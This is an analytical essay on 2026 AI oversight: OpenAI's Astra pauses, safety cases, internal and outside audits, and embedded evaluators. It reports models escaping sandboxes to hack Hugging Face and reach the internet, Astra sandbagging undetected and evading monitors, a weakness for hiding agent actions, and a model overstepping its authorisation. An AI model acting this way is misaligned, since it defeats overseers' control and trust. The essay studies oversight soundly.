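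Any policy will contain some ambiguities, but here OpenAI interpreted its own rule when it already had a product to release. The decision would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had published its interpretation before it knew which models the rule would cover, or had left the question to someone with no stake in the launch.

### The first Critical model

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

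OpenAI paused only the parts of Astra's development that failed to meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported significant costs and delays to research, and an estimated 20 per cent more computing for the work that OpenAI now monitored.

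The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out the top threshold.

The threshold did change what OpenAI did, so it was living oversight by the definition used for the fire-door log. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser, the model built a working attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer. Because of results like that, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, delayed it, added safeguards and limited who could use its advanced cyber abilities.

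It is less clear how far the rule bound OpenAI. The framework let the company end a halt by specifying a Critical standard, and the company itself judged whether it had met that standard. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards at length but doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on the day of the release, also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. One possible response in the *Preparedness Framework* is to require safeguards that hold up against whatever ability to undermine them testers have found. OpenAI argued that Astra had mostly misbehaved on instruction and was less likely than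 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. That may well be right, but an outsider can't tell from the framework how bad the monitoring results would have had to be to stop the release.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time, because its models were reaching thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Rules written before any such model existed will contain some mistakes. But NASA's limits also drifted through revisions that seemed reasonable at the time. If OpenAI publishes the new thresholds before it tests the next model, it will have a harder time fitting them to the results.

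One of the August changes seems better designed than the framework itself. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia had to prove that there was danger.

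### Who made the decision to stop?

OpenAI had already restricted a model before the public learned that the Hugging Face breach was its work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed, then built new evaluations and restored limited access.

On 20 September a model in training exploited an error in the network settings to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and they succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October after repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI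 reported finding no remaining route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

This test was useful because the agents' escapes forced OpenAI to make repairs before it restarted training. But OpenAI both ran the test and decided when it had passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. An agent could have used one of them to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

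On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether the model met that bar.

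OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by cancelling the model outright. The blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. A company might withhold a product that deceives its customers even if it had no safety framework.

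Anthropic's position changed over the same summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, because pausing some environments differs from pausing a model.

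| Decision in 2026 | Cost | What came before it | Who seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra was Critical | Management, partly because of the framework |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | Management, after the incident |
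| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release, though not the base model | Poor results on honesty and staying within scope | Management, after researchers' tests |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its disclosure that Claude models had broken into outside organisations | Management |

Managers explained all the OpenAI decisions in public, and the framework clearly mattered only to the August pause. The effect of outside pressure is harder to isolate. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while Florida's attorney general was publicly criticising the company. The September pause began on the day of the escape, several days before OpenAI told the public, so criticism of that incident can't have caused it. But OpenAI had already spent two months answering for the Hugging Face incident and could expect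 to answer for another escape.

OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before its model crossed a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. InfoCom also cites Anthropic's statement that it had delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any security incident.

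Shared limits would address Kaplan's objection to stopping alone, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce them. It also wants to base them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

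### A committee with the power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company's managers by halting a release it considers unsafe. It has four members and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee in 2024, which made it look more independent. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new for-profit structure, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

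Under those agreements, safety decisions must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company. He is not on the company's own board, but he may observe all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The Californian agreement names only him and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

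The design is strong on paper because the committee has a formal power to stop, a promise made to public officials, and a chair with access to the evidence. But the other three members also sit on OpenAI's board, so they may have trouble opposing plans they have already supported there.

Kolter said the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI had put certain protections in place, but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. No case seems to have become public since. Given this confidentiality, outsiders can infer almost nothing from the lack of public cases about whether the committee has used its power.

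IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had a system that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company statement behind that report, is vaguer about who can give that instruction. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It also says OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which commits the company to less than "must be reviewed" would. The attorneys general could settle some of the doubt without revealing trade secrets by asking the committee each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and refused.

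### Safety cases for AI models

Some researchers want developers not only to test a model against thresholds but also to write a safety case, like the Nimrod's in form but better argued. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

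The argument from inability is the simplest, and it shows how a safety case can fail. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it failed a set of hacking tests. An engineer would look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim may be false even if the evidence is accurate. The tests may have been too easy, the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, at least when instructed to, and this is a defeater for any later argument that rests on poor test scores.

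In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) worked through an inability argument about cyber misuse to assess confidence in its conclusion. They found it difficult to put numbers on that confidence, though trying to do so could improve the argument, and they proposed a way to decide which defeaters, or possible flaws in the argument, to investigate first. Such numbers would matter because doubts about individual claims compound. If a safety case needs five independent claims to hold, and each has 95 per cent confidence, confidence in the conclusion is only 77 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent overall would require about 99.8 per cent confidence in each claim.

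Engineers from older industries think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most of this work tries to justify a finished model at deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions from the start of its design, not simply because the test aircraft didn't crash. They want the safety case to begin before training, continue until the developer retires the model, and rest on a systematic search for hazards. Without that, they warn, it could become "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what the company had already decided.

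They also point out mistakes in how safety cases are built. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Other researchers suggest reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, objects instead that safety cases make people reason worse, and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. His objection is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development.

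Their comparison with aircraft has a weakness, though. An engineer can explain what each part of an engine is for, but nobody designs the inner workings of an AI model, which emerge from training. A developer can document its decisions about the training data and rewards, but it can't yet show from them how the model will behave. OpenAI raised a similar difficulty in guidelines published on 29 September 2026. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star", and said that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

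The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. Some are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as that developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, set a limit on how often models recognise that they are being tested, and let an alert pause a training run automatically. By applying the guidelines during training, OpenAI partly answers the criticism that AI safety cases come too late. But the guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, and Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case into separate stages, because a decision made in one stage can cause danger in another.

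In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process, a firmer commitment than an aspiration. To avoid repeating the failure of the Nimrod safety case, an AI developer needs to assign someone to challenge the argument in its own safety case, and give them enough time and access to do so before it sets a launch date.

### Internal auditors

Jonas Schuett proposed one way to provide such people in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Large companies in other industries often divide responsibility for risk between three groups. Staff manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board, so senior managers can't simply change the information it receives. Schuett argued that internal auditors at an AI developer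 could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate understanding of the company's risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

OpenAI's four-person committee can't examine every training run, and if managers choose what it sees, its power to halt a release will depend on their candour. Its own auditors could bring it facts that managers had not selected.

Internal auditors work for the company, and their careers may depend on people whose projects they criticise. An auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake as Exxon's team at Longford by confirming only that a framework exists, that each model has a safety report and that the right people signed it.

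Reviewers would do better to test a rule by its results, starting with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. They could draw past alerts at random and check whether staff had stopped the run or established in time that the alarm was false. They could also plant fake breaches without telling the people on call. If staff responded correctly to 30 planted breaches in a row, a failure rate of 10 per cent or more would be unlikely, because a team that failed 10 per cent of the time would pass all 30 only about one time in 24.

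## What do outside audits of AI systems check?

An internal auditor's career depends on the company, so lawmakers and AI developers have also turned to outsiders. The longest-running test of a legal duty to have an AI system audited is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results.

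### New York's hiring audits

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not for age or disability. The law sets no ratio at which a tool fails, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.4 has met the audit requirement, although it may still lose a discrimination case. A tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1, so a good ratio doesn't show that the tool picks capable people.

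The employer also decides whether the law applies. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules limit to cases where the tool's output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a person's conclusion. An employer can therefore claim to be exempt by saying that its recruiters only glance at the score. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) cites Wright and colleagues (2024), who found that this discretion makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company is complying. Wright's team had student investigators look up 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18. The other 373 may have had no such tool, decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or broken the law.

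The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received two complaints in two years. Its staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible instances. This second review worked like the back-checks in Gujarat, and it suggests that the department was missing most violations. Complaints were unlikely to reveal them, since rejected applicants seldom know whether software ranked them.

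### DNA software that passed its audits

Critics call it audit-washing when an audit lends false credibility to an inadequate system. Unlike ceremonial oversight, which describes how people carry out a check, the term describes the check's effect on those who rely on its result. Few people can have relied on New York's hiring audits, because so few employers posted them, but courts do rely on audits of DNA software.

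Crime laboratories use this software on samples that may contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, the measure we used earlier to judge a board's approvals. Here it compares how probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if someone else did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

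A laboratory must test DNA analysis software before using it in real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, describes how to do them. The main purpose is to establish which kinds of sample the software can analyze reliably. Judges in two federal cases excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

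Jin and colleagues examined five audits of the DNA analysis software STRmix, by laboratories in New York, Colorado, Florida and Maryland, and concluded that all five could be read as meeting the standard. None listed the kinds of sample that analysts should not run. The Florida and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of people whose DNA was in each sample, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. One New York audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. These underestimates led to some of the software's errors.

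The Maryland audit found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not stated in advance what performance was expected. At a false positive rate of 1.3 per cent, the software would give a result pointing towards 13 of every 1,000 people who had left no DNA. A New York report described the false positives it found as "not a failure of STRmix".

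The wording of ASB 018 allows all this. The standard directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. It defines validation in terms of predetermined specifications but doesn't require anyone to write them down. It also puts accuracy and the analyst's choices in separate requirements. A laboratory can therefore measure accuracy with perfect inputs, show separately that bad inputs change the answer, and never find out how often an analyst using the software gets the right result.

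The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't establish what most laboratories do. Where the wording was ambiguous, Jin and colleagues chose the reading easiest to satisfy. Three of the five audits predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as following it. Around a hundred such reports probably exist, but these five were the only ones in the public repository. Two members of the team regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving the software. Even so, one federal court has already counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting this kind of evidence, so a vague requirement can help convict someone.

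### Auditing the company as well as the model

The biggest AI models do many more things than a hiring tool or a DNA program, and their developers keep most of the relevant information private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders use that private information to verify the developers' safety claims. It recommends auditing the whole company, because a model can do harm through internal use before release, and because testing one model shows little about how managers make decisions or how well the company guards its systems against theft.

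The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change, because a developer may alter a model within days of the audit.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much a given audit can establish:

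| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
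| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels would make audit-washing harder, because a company with an AAL-1 audit could not easily present it as proof that nobody had deceived the auditor. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case would not have qualified for any level. But the labels depend on somebody checking the auditors, which Brundage and colleagues say is still missing. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would gain work from the proposal. Through that work they also know more than most people about what companies withhold from assessors.

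### Why a company might stop at the visible minimum

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents an economic model of the effects of outside access to AI systems. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a bank, and chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to do to prevent harm. The customer buys only if the vendor meets a minimum standard of openness, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalise harm only when someone produces evidence of it.

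Any openness beyond the minimum costs the vendor money and helps others collect evidence against it, so the vendor offers exactly the minimum. Its effort to prevent harm, e, is then

e = (P ÷ k) × (H + A)

where P is the size of the penalty and k is the cost of prevention. H is the vendor's exposure to evidence from its own disclosures and the customer's monitoring, and A is its exposure to outside auditors whose access it doesn't control. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the customer gains little from finding a fault, because it can't credibly threaten to leave. It monitors less, H falls, and the vendor does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

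In one worked example, harm has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no outside audits, the vendor does enough to reduce this to 37 per cent. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27 per cent, and adding strong outside audits reduces it to zero. Under the same formula, an audit strength (A) of about 0.42, less than half the value used in the example, would be enough to reduce the chance of harm to zero however hard it is to switch.

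No real audit removes all harm, and Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration. The model also has one vendor and one round of play, so it leaves out reputation. It is useful because A measures exposure to evidence rather than the number of audits. If the company negotiates what an auditor may see and say, A may be close to zero. With A at 0.1 and high switching costs, the same equations give a 28 per cent chance of harm, modestly lower than 37 per cent.

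### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke everything it grants. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of them.

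METR's earlier reviews for Anthropic show what closer access might add. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including whether the company had provided enough information to support its claims. Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, such as a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic should have left it out of the report.

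Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may not make it dependent, but it could still lose the partnership.

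The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, comes closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

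Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, though a source told the agency that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report.

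### Assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI lets them see some of the internal resources its researchers use, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, which was due to start in early December. It states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on every request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask it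 to remove confidential information from its report.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take a complaint to it directly. The committee can halt a release, so reporting to it may matter more than the public report, if its members act on what they read.

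Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms for what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

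Those conversations are restricted too. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Engineers who tried to raise concerns about the 737 MAX similarly had to work through Boeing's managers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, where they might learn what worries staff.

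METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That may well make the models safer, but Mowshowitz thought it looked more like contract work than an outside assessment.

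OpenAI has also fired three employees who worked on safety. The three have since said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase about employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI told the broadcaster that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

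Based on their published terms, METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, and the OpenAI pilots look more like several AAL-1 audits run in parallel. None of them has yet published a report that shows whether the access was good enough.

### Who could force the issue

All of these arrangements are voluntary. So is the accord that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed at the White House in September, which commits them to independent outside auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its pilots support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausible, but noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

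California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce documents and employees to testify, which an assessor cannot do. But a lawsuit, like the congressional investigation of Boeing, comes after the harm.

California legislators have also proposed rules for the auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813, also from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. That might have persuaded many developers to seek certification, but it also risked repeating what happened in employment law, where judges accepted a procedure without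 asking whether it worked. Developers would also have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The European Union has gone further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, documents the developer writes add to its ordinary disclosures, while the Commission's own evaluations add to A. They cite researchers who warn that the responsible office has too few resources for the evidence it needs. The powers are only months old, and developers will presumably judge them by how often the Commission uses them.

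| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who controls publication | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | The employer | The employer or the software's vendor | The employer, which must post a summary | None for the auditor |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own money | METR, subject to narrow redactions | None |
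| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, apart from computing and equipment | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal models | None, but it can go to a committee that has it |
| European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Yes, within the EU |

### Secrets, numbers and standards

Companies have some good reasons to limit what outsiders see. The details that help an evaluator judge a risk may also help a competitor copy a model or a criminal misuse it, and each additional person with access gives attackers another route in. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers. An evaluator can read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, publish a summary, and give the full report to the board or a regulator.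 These precautions would address most of the risk of theft, and that risk doesn't justify letting a company decide which of its employees an evaluator may talk to.

Finding enough evaluators will be harder. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had only three researchers, who were given two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

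If an incident leaves 50,000 messages and a person needs 20 seconds for each, reading them all takes about 35 working days. Three people working six days each could read only about half. They could read a random sample instead, which would reveal common misbehaviour but could easily miss one message that explains the rest. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, so more testing doesn't necessarily bring better evidence.

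Evaluators have begun to agree on how to report the conditions of their work. METR proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that evaluators disclose limits on their access. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Such rules would let readers see that OpenAI had refused a request, but not whether the model was safe enough.

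A standard for that second question could easily repeat the faults of ASB 018, because developers will want flexible wording and nobody yet knows which tests matter most. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task and the minimum required, and that people other than the intended users help to write them. With AI, this might mean that the evaluator, not the company, writes down before testing which results would count as a failure. If the Maryland laboratory's report had set a limit of 5 per cent at the start, the laboratory could not have called a false negative rate of 16 per cent "as expected".
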